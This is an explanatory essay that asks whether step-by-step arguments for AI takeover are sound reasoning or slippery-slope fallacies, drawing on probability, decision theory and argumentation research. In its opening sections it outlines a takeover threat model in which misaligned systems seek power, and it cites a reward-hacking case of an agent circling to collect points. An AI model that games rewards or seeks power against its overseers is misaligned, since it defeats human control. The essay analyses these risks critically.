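# Step-by-step arguments for AI catastrophe: when they are sound and when they are slippery slope fallacies

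## What a chained catastrophe argument claims

Many people who think that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster argue for it in steps, where each step makes the next one more likely. This is a chained argument. The best-known one concerns AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain power that humans did not mean to give them, to the point where humans permanently lose control of their own future. In plain form it has four steps:

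1. People build AI systems that can make and carry out long, complex plans at least as well as humans can.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, which means that they pursue aims or behave in ways their developers did not intend.
3. Some of the misaligned systems seek power, since power is useful for almost any aim.
4. Nobody stops them in time.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes roughly this argument in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, and also explains why people might deploy such systems despite the danger. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review written for philosophers (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), gives a small example of misalignment. Developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and did not win the race.

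The word "catastrophe" needs a definition too. Carlsmith (2021) gives a six-premise version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and a takeover that left people alive but powerless probably would too. But 80,000 Hours notes that some people would regard AI systems as worthy successors, and someone with that view could accept all four steps and deny that the result is a catastrophe.

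Critics commonly object to the argument in two ways. Some call it a slippery slope, which most people have learned to regard as a fallacy. Others say that so many steps are unlikely to all happen. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the neural-network researcher who blogs as stevinson complains of "long chains of assumptions" that "feel closer to religion than science". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because researchers could reduce the danger at several natural checkpoints along the way. An answer to one of the two objections may not answer the other.

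### Slippery slopes, good and bad

*Living on a Slippery Slope* (LaFollette, 2005) breaks a slippery slope argument into four parts. An act seems permissible. If we do it, a series of small, similar steps will probably lead to certain circumstances. Those circumstances are immoral. Therefore the act is probably immoral too.

Textbook authors have long listed the slippery slope argument among the fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Its example is a warning to someone who has decided not to go to college: without college you will get no degree, without a degree no good job, and without a good job you will not enjoy life. The first link is fine, but the other two are weak, since plenty of people without degrees find good jobs and plenty of people with poor jobs enjoy their lives.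 Jarrette and Daly, in the open textbook chapter *Slippery Slope Arguments*, similarly fault speakers who present an outcome as unavoidable without clear evidence of how or why it would follow. They accept chains of consequences when the speaker states the intermediate steps, supports each one, and shows that the progression is probable.

So the defect is in the links, and an argument with the same outline can have good ones. LaFollette compares two warnings. In the first, an alcoholic who has been sober for two years asks a counselor about having a single drink at an office party. The counselor says no, because one drink will make the next more likely, and before long he will be getting drunk regularly. Most people would call this sensible. In the second, two parents plan a dinner out, and somebody warns them that this small indulgence will lead to larger ones until they mortgage their children's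 education to pay for a world cruise. This warning is ridiculous, even though it has the same form as the first. The difference is that the counselor knows what happened when this man tried to "drink just once" before, and nobody has comparable evidence about the parents.

Considerations like these have somewhat improved the reputation of slippery slope arguments. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, report that philosophers often classed such arguments as inherently weak, but that several had taken a kinder view over the previous two decades. Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, found that textbook authors disagreed about what the error was, with some tracing it to vague concepts, some to the treatment of precedents and some to doubtful causal claims. Two of the four types of argument that Govier distinguished need not involve any logical error.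 According to Walton (1992), a slippery slope argument can reasonably shift the burden of proof to the other side if it is used correctly.

Some philosophers who accept that slippery slope arguments can be reasonable still have doubts about them. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, quotes a later admission by Walton that it is difficult or even impossible to find one example in the literature that meets every requirement for a reasonable argument. LaFollette accepts that some are cogent but would rather people stopped using them, because the empirical evidence provides all the real support and the talk of slopes mostly adds fear. Fumagalli (2018), in *Slipping on Slippery Slope Arguments*, replies that such blanket advice does not withstand scrutiny. None of these writers treats an argument as fallacious because of its form alone.

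The takeover argument is probably also not a slippery slope in the strict sense, because its steps are different kinds of event rather than small variations on one another. Building a system, finding it misaligned and failing to stop it form an ordinary causal chain. LaFollette compares such chains to a cliff, and says that someone who sets off explosives above a Swiss village, even on a month-long timer, has not taken the first step down a slope. Hinton likewise holds that an argument from material consequences stays the same kind of argument however long and winding the chain of causes. The strict sense better fits the warning that people who let AI systems make minor decisions will then let them make slightly larger ones, and so on until humans decide nothing important. But even if the label is wrong, the objection behind it may still hold, since it is that nobody has shown that one step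 leads to the next, and this can be true of any chained argument.

### Connection, probability and decision

People debating AI tend to conflate three questions: whether the steps are connected, how probable the whole chain is, and what to do about it.

Connection means that there is a reason to expect one step to lead to another. For example, the usual reason to expect misalignment to lead to power-seeking is what Bales and colleagues call the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, the claim that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding destruction, help with a wide variety of final goals. One can dispute this thesis, but it is at least a proposed mechanism, which the warning about dinner and the world cruise lacks.

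Probability requires some arithmetic. The conditional probability P(B|A) is how probable B is on the assumption that A is true. To find the probability that several steps all happen, one uses the chain rule: take the probability of the first step, and multiply it by the probability of each later step given all the earlier ones. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Suppose a traveler has to change planes in the evening. The first flight has a 30% chance of landing late (A). If it does, the traveler has a 50% chance of missing the connection (B). If both happen, there is a 40% chance that the last flight of the night is full (C). The chance that all three happen, leaving the traveler to sleep at the airport, is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%.

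The conditions make a large difference here. Suppose the traveler misses a connection on 16% of all trips, including those with punctual flights, and the last flight is full on 10% of all evenings. Multiplying these overall figures gives 0.3 × 0.16 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is less than a tenth of the correct answer. The result is too low because a late arrival makes a missed connection much more likely, and on an evening of delays many other stranded passengers will want the same last seats. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages and multiplying badly judged probabilities.

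The same rule applies to the takeover argument. If each of its four steps has a conditional probability of 90%, the probability of all four is about 66%. At 47% each it is about 5%, and at 20% each it is less than 0.2%. People who object to "so many steps" are right that every uncertain step lowers the total. But the number of steps alone is a poor guide to the total, since ten steps at 90% each are more probable together (about 35%) than two steps at 50% each (25%).

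A chain like this is conjunctive, meaning that every listed condition must hold. When takeover looks conjunctive, survival can look disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, for instance because scientific barriers keep the systems from becoming powerful enough. But disaster may also be disjunctive. The traveler could also sleep at the airport because of a snowstorm or a lost passport, so 6% is only a lower bound on the chance of a night there. Likewise, the probability of one takeover chain is a lower bound on the probability of takeover by any route.

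### Calling it fallacious and calling it improbable

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An inductive argument is strong if its premises make its conclusion probable. The four-step argument can be written in a valid form, but this does not help much, because nobody knows today whether all four steps will come true. For an uncertain chain, it makes more sense to call the argument sound if it gives its conclusion the probability that the evidence warrants. In this sense, a chain can be a sound argument for a 5% chance of takeover but a very weak argument that takeover will happen. Bales and colleagues advise reading such arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, rather than proven or very probable.

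A chained argument is therefore fallacious when its reasoning is faulty, because a link has no support or the arguer has exaggerated its likelihood, and not merely because its conclusion is improbable. The traveler's 6% is a low probability, but nothing is wrong with the reasoning behind it. "The forecast says rain, so you will certainly spend the night at the airport" is bad reasoning even if the traveler does end up there.

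The two charges also commit the critic to different claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a fallacy, so a critic who says "slippery slope" should be able to name the unsupported step. If the critic succeeds, this particular argument gives little or no reason to expect a takeover. Takeover could still be likely, because there may be better arguments for it or other routes to it. A critic who says "improbable" is making a forecast and needs grounds for it. To put the four-step chain below 1%, for example, the critic must think that the steps average less than about 32% each (as a geometric mean), given the earlier ones, which may be because one step is very unlikely.

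80,000 Hours reports that when Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review his argument in 2021, their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A reviewer could arrive at the lowest estimate by finding one or two of the steps extremely unlikely, without thinking that the argument contains a fallacy.

### What a 5% chance is worth

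Whether to take precautions depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a chain of three steps at 80% each, finds that the last step has about a 50% chance of following from the first, and concludes that this is not likely at all. That seems a fair reply to someone who claimed the last step was nearly certain. But it would be terrible advice on whether to take precautions if the last step were the loss of a city.

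Much smaller figures can matter too. Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5%, which he called "disturbingly substantive", and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. 80,000 Hours considers even a 1% chance of human extinction worth taking very seriously. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, even if a crash required four separate things to go wrong.

A bad version of this reasoning is the "apocalyptic" slippery slope that LaFollette discusses, in which the proponent admits that the outcome may be unlikely but says it is so terrible that the mere risk is reason enough to refrain. By the same reasoning, someone could oppose educating the poor because it might lead to a nuclear meltdown. The meltdown would be as terrible as in an argument against nuclear power, but nobody would take the warning seriously, because there is no evidence that education has any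 such effect. However terrible a harm is, it is no reason to refrain from an action without evidence that the action could cause it. Where there is such evidence, LaFollette advises weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the likelihood and importance of the benefits, and remembering that refraining also has consequences.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and what must be given up for it. Suppose a measure would cut by a fifth the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the risk is 5%, the measure lowers it to 4%, which, with about eight billion people alive, is equivalent on average to saving 80 million lives. If the risk is 0.00002%, the same measure is equivalent to saving about 320. Both figures leave out future generations, and neither shows which measures would work. The fifth claim in 80,000 Hours' argument, that work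 on the problem is tractable and neglected, belongs here because it is a reason to think that prevention efforts would achieve something, rather than a step on the way to takeover. Someone could believe the risk is 5%, favor a large budget for safety research for that reason, and still oppose a halt to AI development because of the benefits it would forgo.

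## The standard a slippery slope argument has to meet

Someone who makes a slippery slope argument advises against a proposed act because of what they say it will lead to. The psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have developed an account of when such advice is good, which makes LaFollette's weighing of harms against benefits more exact.

### Probability and loss

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) give a Bayesian account in *The Slippery Slope Argument*. They treat belief as a matter of degree, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and judge an argument by how probable the evidence makes its conclusion. They define a fallacy as a probabilistically weak inductive argument. On this definition too, form alone does not make an argument a fallacy.

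Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, illustrate this with another textbook fallacy, the argument from ignorance. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument. But "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared in the tests" may be a good one, depending on the tests. Suppose there is an 80% chance, before any testing, that the drug is harmless. If the test passes 95% of harmless drugs and catches 90% of toxic ones, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that a drug which passes is harmless is

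(0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 97%.

If the test catches only 10% of toxic drugs, the answer is 81%, which is hardly better than before the test. The argument has the same wording in both cases. Hahn and Oaksford think the ghost argument is so weak because people doubt anybody has a good test for ghosts and find ghosts improbable to begin with.

Slippery slope arguments differ from most other textbook fallacies because they recommend a decision, so their strength depends on how much people care about the outcome as well as how likely it is. Hahn and Oaksford describe someone who opposes a ban on private automatic weapons because it would be the first step toward a communist state. This argument is weak because the ban is so unlikely to have that effect. They also compare the warning that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will increase listening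 to reggae. Even if both effects were equally likely, only the first would be much of a reason to keep cannabis illegal.

A slippery slope argument is stronger when the bad outcome C is worse and when P(C|A), the probability of C given the first act A, is higher. Corner and colleagues note that philosophers of applied ethics had already said much the same informally. Decision theory adds a way to combine the probability of the outcome with how bad it is.

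### What the act adds

The usual rule in decision theory is to maximize expected utility. For each available act, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability given that act, and adds up the results. The best act is the one with the highest total. In the simplest case there is one bad outcome, C, which would cause a certain loss, and the act A has a certain benefit. The totals are then

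doing A: benefit − P(C|A) × loss

not doing A: − P(C|not A) × loss

Not doing A is better if its total is higher, and rearranging the terms gives the condition for a successful argument against A:

[P(C|A) − P(C|not A)] × loss > benefit.

The part in square brackets is the counterfactual increment, the amount by which the act raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with not doing it.

Suppose a café asks a town for permission to put a few tables in a small park. An objector says that other businesses will then want the same, and that after enough small concessions the park will be gone. Suppose also that the chance of losing the park is 5% if the town agrees and 4% if it refuses, because developers have wanted the land for years. Losing the park would be a $1 million loss, and the tables are worth $20,000. The tables add one percentage point of risk, which is an expected loss of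 $10,000, so the objector's argument fails. Using the full 5% would give an expected loss of $50,000 and make the argument seem right, but most of that risk exists even if the town refuses.

Dividing the benefit by the loss turns the rule into a threshold. Here 20/1,000 is 2%, so the objector needs to show that the tables would raise the risk by more than two percentage points. This is useful when nobody trusts the exact figures. If the risk without the tables were 2% instead of 4%, the increase would be three points and the objector would win. The argument therefore depends as much on P(C|not A) as on P(C|A), although people who make slippery slope arguments seldom mention P(C|not A).

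Corner and colleagues mostly discuss P(C|A) by itself. However, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) cites a definition by Rizzo and Whitman under which the first decision must raise the likelihood of the "danger case". This requires comparing P(C|A) with the probability of C without A. The act must also cause the difference. Even if heroin use were much more common among cannabis users than among other people, this might be because the same people are drawn to both drugs. Keeping cannabis illegal would then not prevent much heroin use.

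LaFollette discusses the dispute over physician-assisted suicide, where the comparison matters. Critics predict that some patients' choice to die will not be sufficiently voluntary, that poor people and minorities will fare worst, and that inadequate pain relief will lead some patients to choose death too early. LaFollette replies that legalization did not create these problems, since doctors already undertreat pain and the American health system is already often unfair to the poor. The critics could still be right, because poor pain relief could do more harm once patients have the option of dying. But they need to estimate how much more harm legalization would cause, which they cannot do just by listing the existing system's faults.

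The increment also depends on whose decision it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 5% if development continues as now and 1% if every developer stops. A government that could stop them all could lower that chance by four percentage points. A single company that stopped might lower it by only about a tenth of a point, if its rivals would build much the same systems a few months later. When people at an AI company say that someone else will build it anyway, they are making a claim about P(C|not A). The claim may be true, but it needs evidence like any other step, since one company's restraint could also slow its rivals or make an agreement easier. Even if true, it does not show that takeover is unlikely, and it is no reason to oppose an agreement that would bind every developer.

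The arguer must assess the act's benefits as carefully as its harms. Those benefits include preventing other harms and any good changes the act would lead to later. In LaFollette's example, giving up nuclear power might make electricity extremely expensive or leave a country too dependent on fossil fuels, so avoiding those problems counts as a benefit of using it.

### How people rate slippery slopes

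Corner and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of slippery slope arguments follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four short arguments and rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 10. The topics were identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, the distribution of newspapers to a small shop, and an end to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs.

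The experiment used a 2 × 2 design in which the outcome was either likely or unlikely, and either very bad or moderately bad. In one version of the euthanasia story, opponents feared an increase in "medical murder", and the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write. In another, opponents feared that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile, and the association said that most patients were unconcerned. Each student read four arguments, one of each kind and each on a different topic.

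Both factors had a clear effect. According to Corner's thesis, which analyzes the same experiment in more detail, arguments with likely outcomes scored about one point higher than those with unlikely outcomes, and arguments with very bad outcomes scored slightly more than one point higher than those with moderately bad ones. Arguments were most convincing when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and least convincing when it was unlikely and moderately bad.

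But the results did not fully fit decision theory. If people multiply probability by loss, a change in probability should matter more when the loss is larger. Raising a probability from 10% to 50% adds 4 to the expected loss if the loss is 10, and 40 if the loss is 100. Corner and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, which statisticians call an interaction. They suspected that they had too few participants to detect one, and said that they had found one in later work.

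The thesis makes that explanation less convincing. Corner ran three more versions of the experiment and still found no significant interaction when he pooled all four, with 313 people in total. One of the four, with 97 sixth-form students, did have a significant interaction on its own, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Probability affected the ratings more when the outcome was only moderately bad. So the students responded to both probability and loss, but there is little sign that they multiplied the two.

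This kind of experiment can show how people rate arguments but not whether the arguments are right. The students learned from the story whether the outcome was likely. In a real debate about euthanasia, somebody has to find this out, and a false report about what doctors expect can make an argument seem convincing. Corner accepts that descriptive work alone cannot settle what counts as a good argument. Decision theory provides the reason for using probability and loss as the standard, and that reason would still hold if the students had ignored both.

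In another experiment in the thesis, participants read warnings that described a bad outcome and the sacrifice needed to avoid it. They rated the outcome as slightly less bad when the sacrifice was large. Under decision theory this is a mistake, because how bad a flood is doesn't depend on how much people must give up to prevent it. Corner tentatively suggests that people who are unwilling to make a big sacrifice feel more comfortable if they think less is at stake. If this is right, someone whose salary or investments depend on AI might judge a catastrophe to be less serious than they otherwise would, so it is safer to estimate the loss before considering what prevention would require.

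### Giving a reason for the prediction

A rival theory of fallacies, pragma-dialectics, comes from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. They treat an argument as a move in a discussion between people who want to resolve a disagreement reasonably. They set out ten rules for such a discussion and define a fallacy as a move that breaks one of them. For example, participants must defend their claims when asked, and must not attack a position that nobody has taken.

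Stancu (2024) applies the theory to slippery slopes in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*. Under the theory, anyone who defends a claim with a recognized pattern of argument, such as reasoning from consequences, must apply the pattern correctly. An arguer who predicts a bad consequence "without any further reason" and then concludes that nobody should take the first step breaks this rule, even if the prediction later comes true.

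This covers a case that the Bayesian account can miss. A person who says "if we build this system, we will lose control of everything" and then refuses to explain why has argued badly, however likely that outcome is. The other side has no reasoning to examine and cannot find out which step the two of them disagree about.

But giving a reason is easy, and Corner argues that pragma-dialectics offers no good way to judge how strong the reason is. He compares two circular arguments. One person believes in God because the Bible says so, and trusts the Bible because it is the word of God. Another believes in electrons because of tracks in a cloud chamber, and takes the tracks as signs of electrons. The second argument is clearly better, although the two dialogues have almost the same structure. Corner also compares the rules of discussion to the rules of a court. A judge may exclude a confession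 that the police obtained under duress, but the jury still has to decide what the remaining evidence proves. Likewise, we have to judge how strong someone's evidence is before we can decide whether they have met the burden of proof.

Stancu wants to combine the two theories, using pragma-dialectics to identify when someone has committed the fallacy and a "soft" form of Bayesianism to explain why people find some slippery slope arguments persuasive. Strict Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Soft Bayesians start from how people actually reason, including their biases, and use probability mainly as a convenient way to describe that reasoning.

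Stancu rejects the strict version partly because it can handle gradual effects, such as an increase in drug use, but not slopes on which people's attitudes change. This seems mistaken, since a change in attitude is an event, and one can ask how likely it is. Corner and colleagues even define a slippery slope argument as one claiming that allowing A will lead people to see an outcome they now reject as acceptable. Stancu's other reason is better: the laws of probability contain no rules for how people with opposing views should conduct a discussion. Hahn and Oaksford agree that such rules would still be useful even if everyone accepted a Bayesian standard, because the strongest argument may never be heard if one side can silence the other.

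The soft version, however, is too weak for judging arguments about catastrophe, because it explains why people find a chain of steps persuasive but does not help anyone decide whether to believe it. Combining the discussion rules with the strict standard would be more useful. An arguer would then have to give a reason for each step when challenged, and those reasons would have to show that the act raises the probability of catastrophe enough to outweigh its benefit. A detailed account of how AI systems might seize power could meet the first requirement but fail the second if it supports only a small increase in the probability of a takeover.

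### Telling good slopes from bad ones

David Enoch, like LaFollette, would rather people avoided slippery slope arguments, and his reason is itself a slippery slope argument. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope* (2001), he says that these arguments rely on people's imperfect ability to draw distinctions and stick to them. If people could always tell an acceptable act from an unacceptable one and behave accordingly, the first step would be harmless. But good slippery slope arguments are also hard to tell from bad ones. People who use the good ones will therefore end up using the bad ones, so he concludes that they should use none.

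According to a reader's summary on Rabbi Michael Abraham's website, Enoch adds that bad slippery slope arguments do harm because they stop people from doing worthwhile things, and that avoiding all slippery slope arguments would have better results than the present mixture of good and bad ones. Abraham replies that nobody has to accept every slippery slope argument, since people can weigh the expected damage and its likelihood against what they would lose by refraining. This does not fully answer Enoch, who doubts that people can do the weighing reliably.

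Corner replies that the participants in his experiments had no difficulty distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. This is only a partial answer, because the researchers had written the likelihood of the outcome into each story, whereas in a real dispute people usually disagree about the likelihood. Ratings from a single session also can't show whether using good arguments makes people more tolerant of bad ones over the years.

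A better reply is to hold Enoch's argument to the same standard as any other. The act (A) is using a good slippery slope argument, and the feared outcome (C) is that people come to accept bad ones. But people will hear and accept many bad ones anyway, so P(C|not A) is already high, and one more careful argument probably raises the probability of C only a little. The benefit is that people heed a justified warning, which could be very valuable. The probability of C might fall by more if everybody gave up these arguments at once, but no individual arguer can bring that about.

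Enoch's objection also applies only to slippery slopes in the strict sense, where people fail to maintain a distinction. The four-step takeover argument does not depend on such a failure, although it can be weak for other reasons.

### Defending the status quo

LaFollette thinks slippery slope arguments mostly serve to defend the status quo by making people afraid of change. One of his examples is a prominent American preacher who opposed the abolition of slavery in 1846, arguing that Black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. Another is Thomas Taylor, who answered Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 argument for women's rights with a parody claiming that the same reasoning would lead to rights for animals, which he expected readers to find absurd.

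The preacher's prediction was reasonable, since abolition did make Black governors and judges more likely. His mistake was to count that outcome as a loss. People who apply the decision rule can make the same mistake, because they have to put a value on the outcome and will normally use the values of their own time. The danger is greatest for slopes on which attitudes change. If people in the future would approve of something that horrifies people today, their judgment may have decayed, or they may have learned something. Anyone who calls an outcome bad therefore has to argue that it is, rather than rely on the audience's disgust. This is fairly easy for human extinction, but harder for a future in which people are content to let AI systems make most decisions.

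LaFollette also objects that these arguments make every slope seem to lead downward, when small steps can also lead to improvement. The rule can account for this because improvements count as part of the benefit. It also doesn't automatically favor the status quo, since it requires an estimate of what will happen if people do not act. Both sides of the AI debate can make slippery slope arguments. One person may say that giving AI systems a little more autonomy will end in loss of human control, and another that a modest reporting requirement will end in state control of all computing. Each needs to show that the first step would make the predicted outcome considerably more likely.

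LaFollette prefers plain evidence to talk of slopes, and the reason is easiest to see where there is a good record. If someone proposed raising the speed limit on American highways to 90 miles per hour, opponents could point to what happened to the death rate when limits rose from 55 to 65, and they would have no need to talk about slopes. He is probably right that the label adds nothing, since anyone with good estimates of the increment, the loss and the benefit can state them without it, and using the word without those estimates adds only rhetorical force.

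LaFollette's advice to look at the evidence is good, but following it will often produce another argument in steps. He admits that people typically lack the knowledge to predict the results of complex policies precisely. They can calculate a rate from records of earlier changes in speed limits, but not for AI takeovers, because none has happened. For an event without precedent, people usually have to divide the path to it into steps and look for evidence about each.

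### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Under this decision rule, if the loss is large enough, even a tiny increment in its probability outweighs any ordinary benefit. With a loss of one trillion and an increment of one in a billion, the expected loss is 1,000, far more than a benefit of 20. This is a problem because someone who is losing the argument can respond by describing a worse catastrophe. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

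Corner and colleagues accept the mild form of this consequence, that a catastrophic outcome can be reason enough to avoid an act even if the outcome is improbable. It is hard to accept this without also having to avoid every act for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

An unsupported story, such as LaFollette's warning that educating the poor might lead to a nuclear meltdown, does not show that an action raises the risk of disaster even slightly. There is no more reason to think that education would cause a meltdown than that it would prevent one, for example by producing more competent engineers. If education has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a meltdown and the same chance of preventing one, the net change in risk is zero, so education adds nothing to the expected loss, however large the loss would be.

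It also helps to consider the disasters that could follow from not building AI. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help prevent one, for instance by speeding up vaccine development during a pandemic. Someone who counts the remote disasters that could follow from only one choice, whether building AI or not building it, will always favor the other.

Disputes over precaution have a similar history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that critics have called such principles paralyzing and unscientific and accused them of promoting irrational fear. A principle that forbade every act with a possible catastrophic outcome would be paralyzing, because refraining can have catastrophic outcomes too. The entry also notes that there are many precautionary principles, and not all of them are so crude. Fumagalli's *A novel type of precautionary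 argument for situations of severe uncertainty* (2025) defends a "precautionary slippery slope argument" for science and policy decisions under severe uncertainty. Such arguments could be useful when people can see how an act might lead to disaster but cannot credibly estimate the probability. They would still need some reason to think the act makes the disaster more likely, because otherwise they would apply equally well to not acting.

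None of this entirely removes the problem. If there is good evidence for a tiny increment, the rule still recommends giving up a great deal to avoid a large enough loss. Some people accept this, and others conclude that one should not maximize expected value when the probabilities are extremely small. The AI debate does not have to settle this disagreement if the probability is anywhere near Carlsmith's 5%, which is not tiny. The disagreement matters more for someone who accepts the lowest estimate among his reviewers, one in five million. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-five-million risk from a one-in-500-million risk by thinking about the steps, yet the expected loss is a hundred times larger in the first case.

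## Identifying what connects one step to the next

To estimate how much an act raises the risk of disaster, we need to know how each step would cause the next. Without that, a step-by-step argument is just a list of events in order of severity, and the textbooks are right to call it a fallacy. The first task is therefore to write down the mechanism by which each step would lead to the next.

People often leave out the steps between the first and the last. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. The aim was to prevent often fatal faults in mitochondria, which generate a cell's energy. Opponents called this the first step towards "designer babies", and The Economist replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, considers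 the exchange a stalemate. The opponents had named only the first and last steps, so nobody could check what would happen in between. It was up to them to supply the missing steps, but The Economist had not shown that they couldn't.

### Slopes and cliffs

A slippery slope in LaFollette's sense runs through small, similar steps, while an ordinary causal chain is more like a cliff. LaFollette takes this comparison from the legal scholar Eric Lode. Physical causes alone produce the fall from a cliff.

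Opponents of physician-assisted suicide fear that doctors will make slightly wider exceptions to the rule against taking life, and become less horrified by killing as the exceptions accumulate, until some doctor kills a patient without justification. In this argument, each step leads to the next by changing what people regard as normal. The later doctors are not the ones who began the process, and the first doctors did not make them do anything.

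LaFollette also distinguishes slippery slope arguments from two similar kinds of argument. In a consistency argument, the reason for doing one thing is an equally good reason for doing something terrible, so it can't be a good enough reason for the first. One can answer it by finding a relevant difference between the two cases. An argument from cumulative effects concerns the harm done when many people do something that would be harmless if only one person did it, such as 10,000 people walking on the grass. This harm doesn't depend on anyone moving on to something worse, and the answer might be to limit how many people do it.

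These distinctions determine what evidence to look for. Assessing a causal chain requires studying the physical or technical process, while assessing a slippery slope requires knowing how people and institutions behave after they make a small concession.

Sudden AI takeover is mostly a causal chain, so the relevant evidence mainly concerns the systems' behavior and abilities. But one part of the scenario may still be a slippery slope, since companies could give their systems a little more access and autonomy with each release, and each increase could make the next seem ordinary. A critic who attacks only that part doesn't address the rest of the chain.

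### Gray zones and broken principles

Walton thinks every slippery slope has a gray zone. Someone who takes the first step in a series can at first stop whenever she likes. Somewhere in the gray zone she loses that ability, though nobody can say in advance exactly where, and from then on she will continue to a catastrophic end. In his example, a father advises his daughter never to try heroin, even once. Some people become addicted very easily and others can control their use for a long time, so she could not know which dose would leave her unable to quit. Walton calls the forces that push a person along "drivers." Here pleasure drives the early steps and withdrawal symptoms drive the later ones.

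A government that plans to rely more and more on AI systems, and to stop if things start to look bad, could be in Alice's position. At some point it may become unable to function without them, and it may not notice when that happens. Its ability to turn back at the beginning is therefore little evidence that it could do so later.

Against this account, Hinton argues that Alice's later doses are not really decisions, because she would know that she ought to stop and carry on anyway. On his view, addiction is a chain of physical causes, no different in kind from river pollution that kills wildlife and endangers people. He also objects that Walton counts as drivers things as different as precedent, vagueness and technological change. Finally, he asks what force a warning against the first dose has if Alice still has control after taking it.

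The last objection seems weak to me as a point about probability. A first dose can make addiction more likely without making it certain, and the higher risk can be reason enough to refuse it.

His other complaints are fairer. "Driver" is only a name, so anyone who uses it still has to say what the force is and why it would be strong enough.

Hinton would reserve the term "slippery slope" for arguments about principles. In such an argument, accepting proposal (a) would break a principle that people have relied on until now. They need that principle to argue against later proposals (b), (c) and so on to (z), and (z) is clearly undesirable. Rizzo and Whitman take a similar view in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, reasoning that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require justification.

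Hinton tests his scheme on the claim that same-sex marriage will lead to marriage with children, close relatives or animals. Same-sex marriage breaks the principle that marriage is between a man and a woman. But that principle was never the reason for forbidding the other marriages, since a man may not marry his sister even though she is female, so the argument fails at its second premise. A similar argument against euthanasia is stronger. If doctors may end a life to relieve physical pain, it becomes harder to explain why they may not do so for psychological pain. But doctors may not follow the principle of always trying to preserve life even now, since they commonly withhold some treatments from dying patients.

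In debates about AI, the scheme shows why it helps to state a principle precisely before granting an exception to it. Suppose an army requires a human to approve every use of a weapon, and wants an exception for shooting down incoming missiles because humans react too slowly. If the only principle anyone has stated is that a human approves every use of a weapon, the exception breaks it, and opponents of autonomous attack drones will need a new argument. If the principle is that a human approves every attack on people, the exception is consistent with it, and opponents can still rely on it.

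### How one decision makes another easier

Even a precise principle may not hold, because other people may ignore it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, an article about legislation and court rulings, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) asks whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between decision A and decision B, rather than whether we can draw one. He counts any case as a slippery slope if A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about B, which you oppose.

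LaFollette objects that Volokh's definition covers every argument from bad consequences. It probably is too broad as a definition. But for forecasting, it is better to ask, as Volokh does, whether one step makes people more likely to take the next, because people sometimes abandon a line they could easily defend and sometimes hold one that makes little sense.

Volokh describes six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation. The table pairs each with a possible counterpart in the argument that a modest AI rule, such as a requirement to report large training runs, would lead to heavy state control.

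| What changes | From gun registration to confiscation | From AI reporting to state control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The government knows which homes to search | The government knows which data centers to take over |
| Legal powers | The registry may give police probable cause for a search | A report may give officials grounds for an inspection |
| Attitudes | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege | People come to see training a model as a privilege |
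| Attention | Busy people ignore each small change | Busy people ignore each new duty |
| Momentum | Supporters of gun control find legislators easier to persuade | Supporters of AI regulation find legislators easier to persuade |
| Political power | Fewer people own guns, so gun owners have fewer votes | Small developers give up, so the industry has fewer voices |

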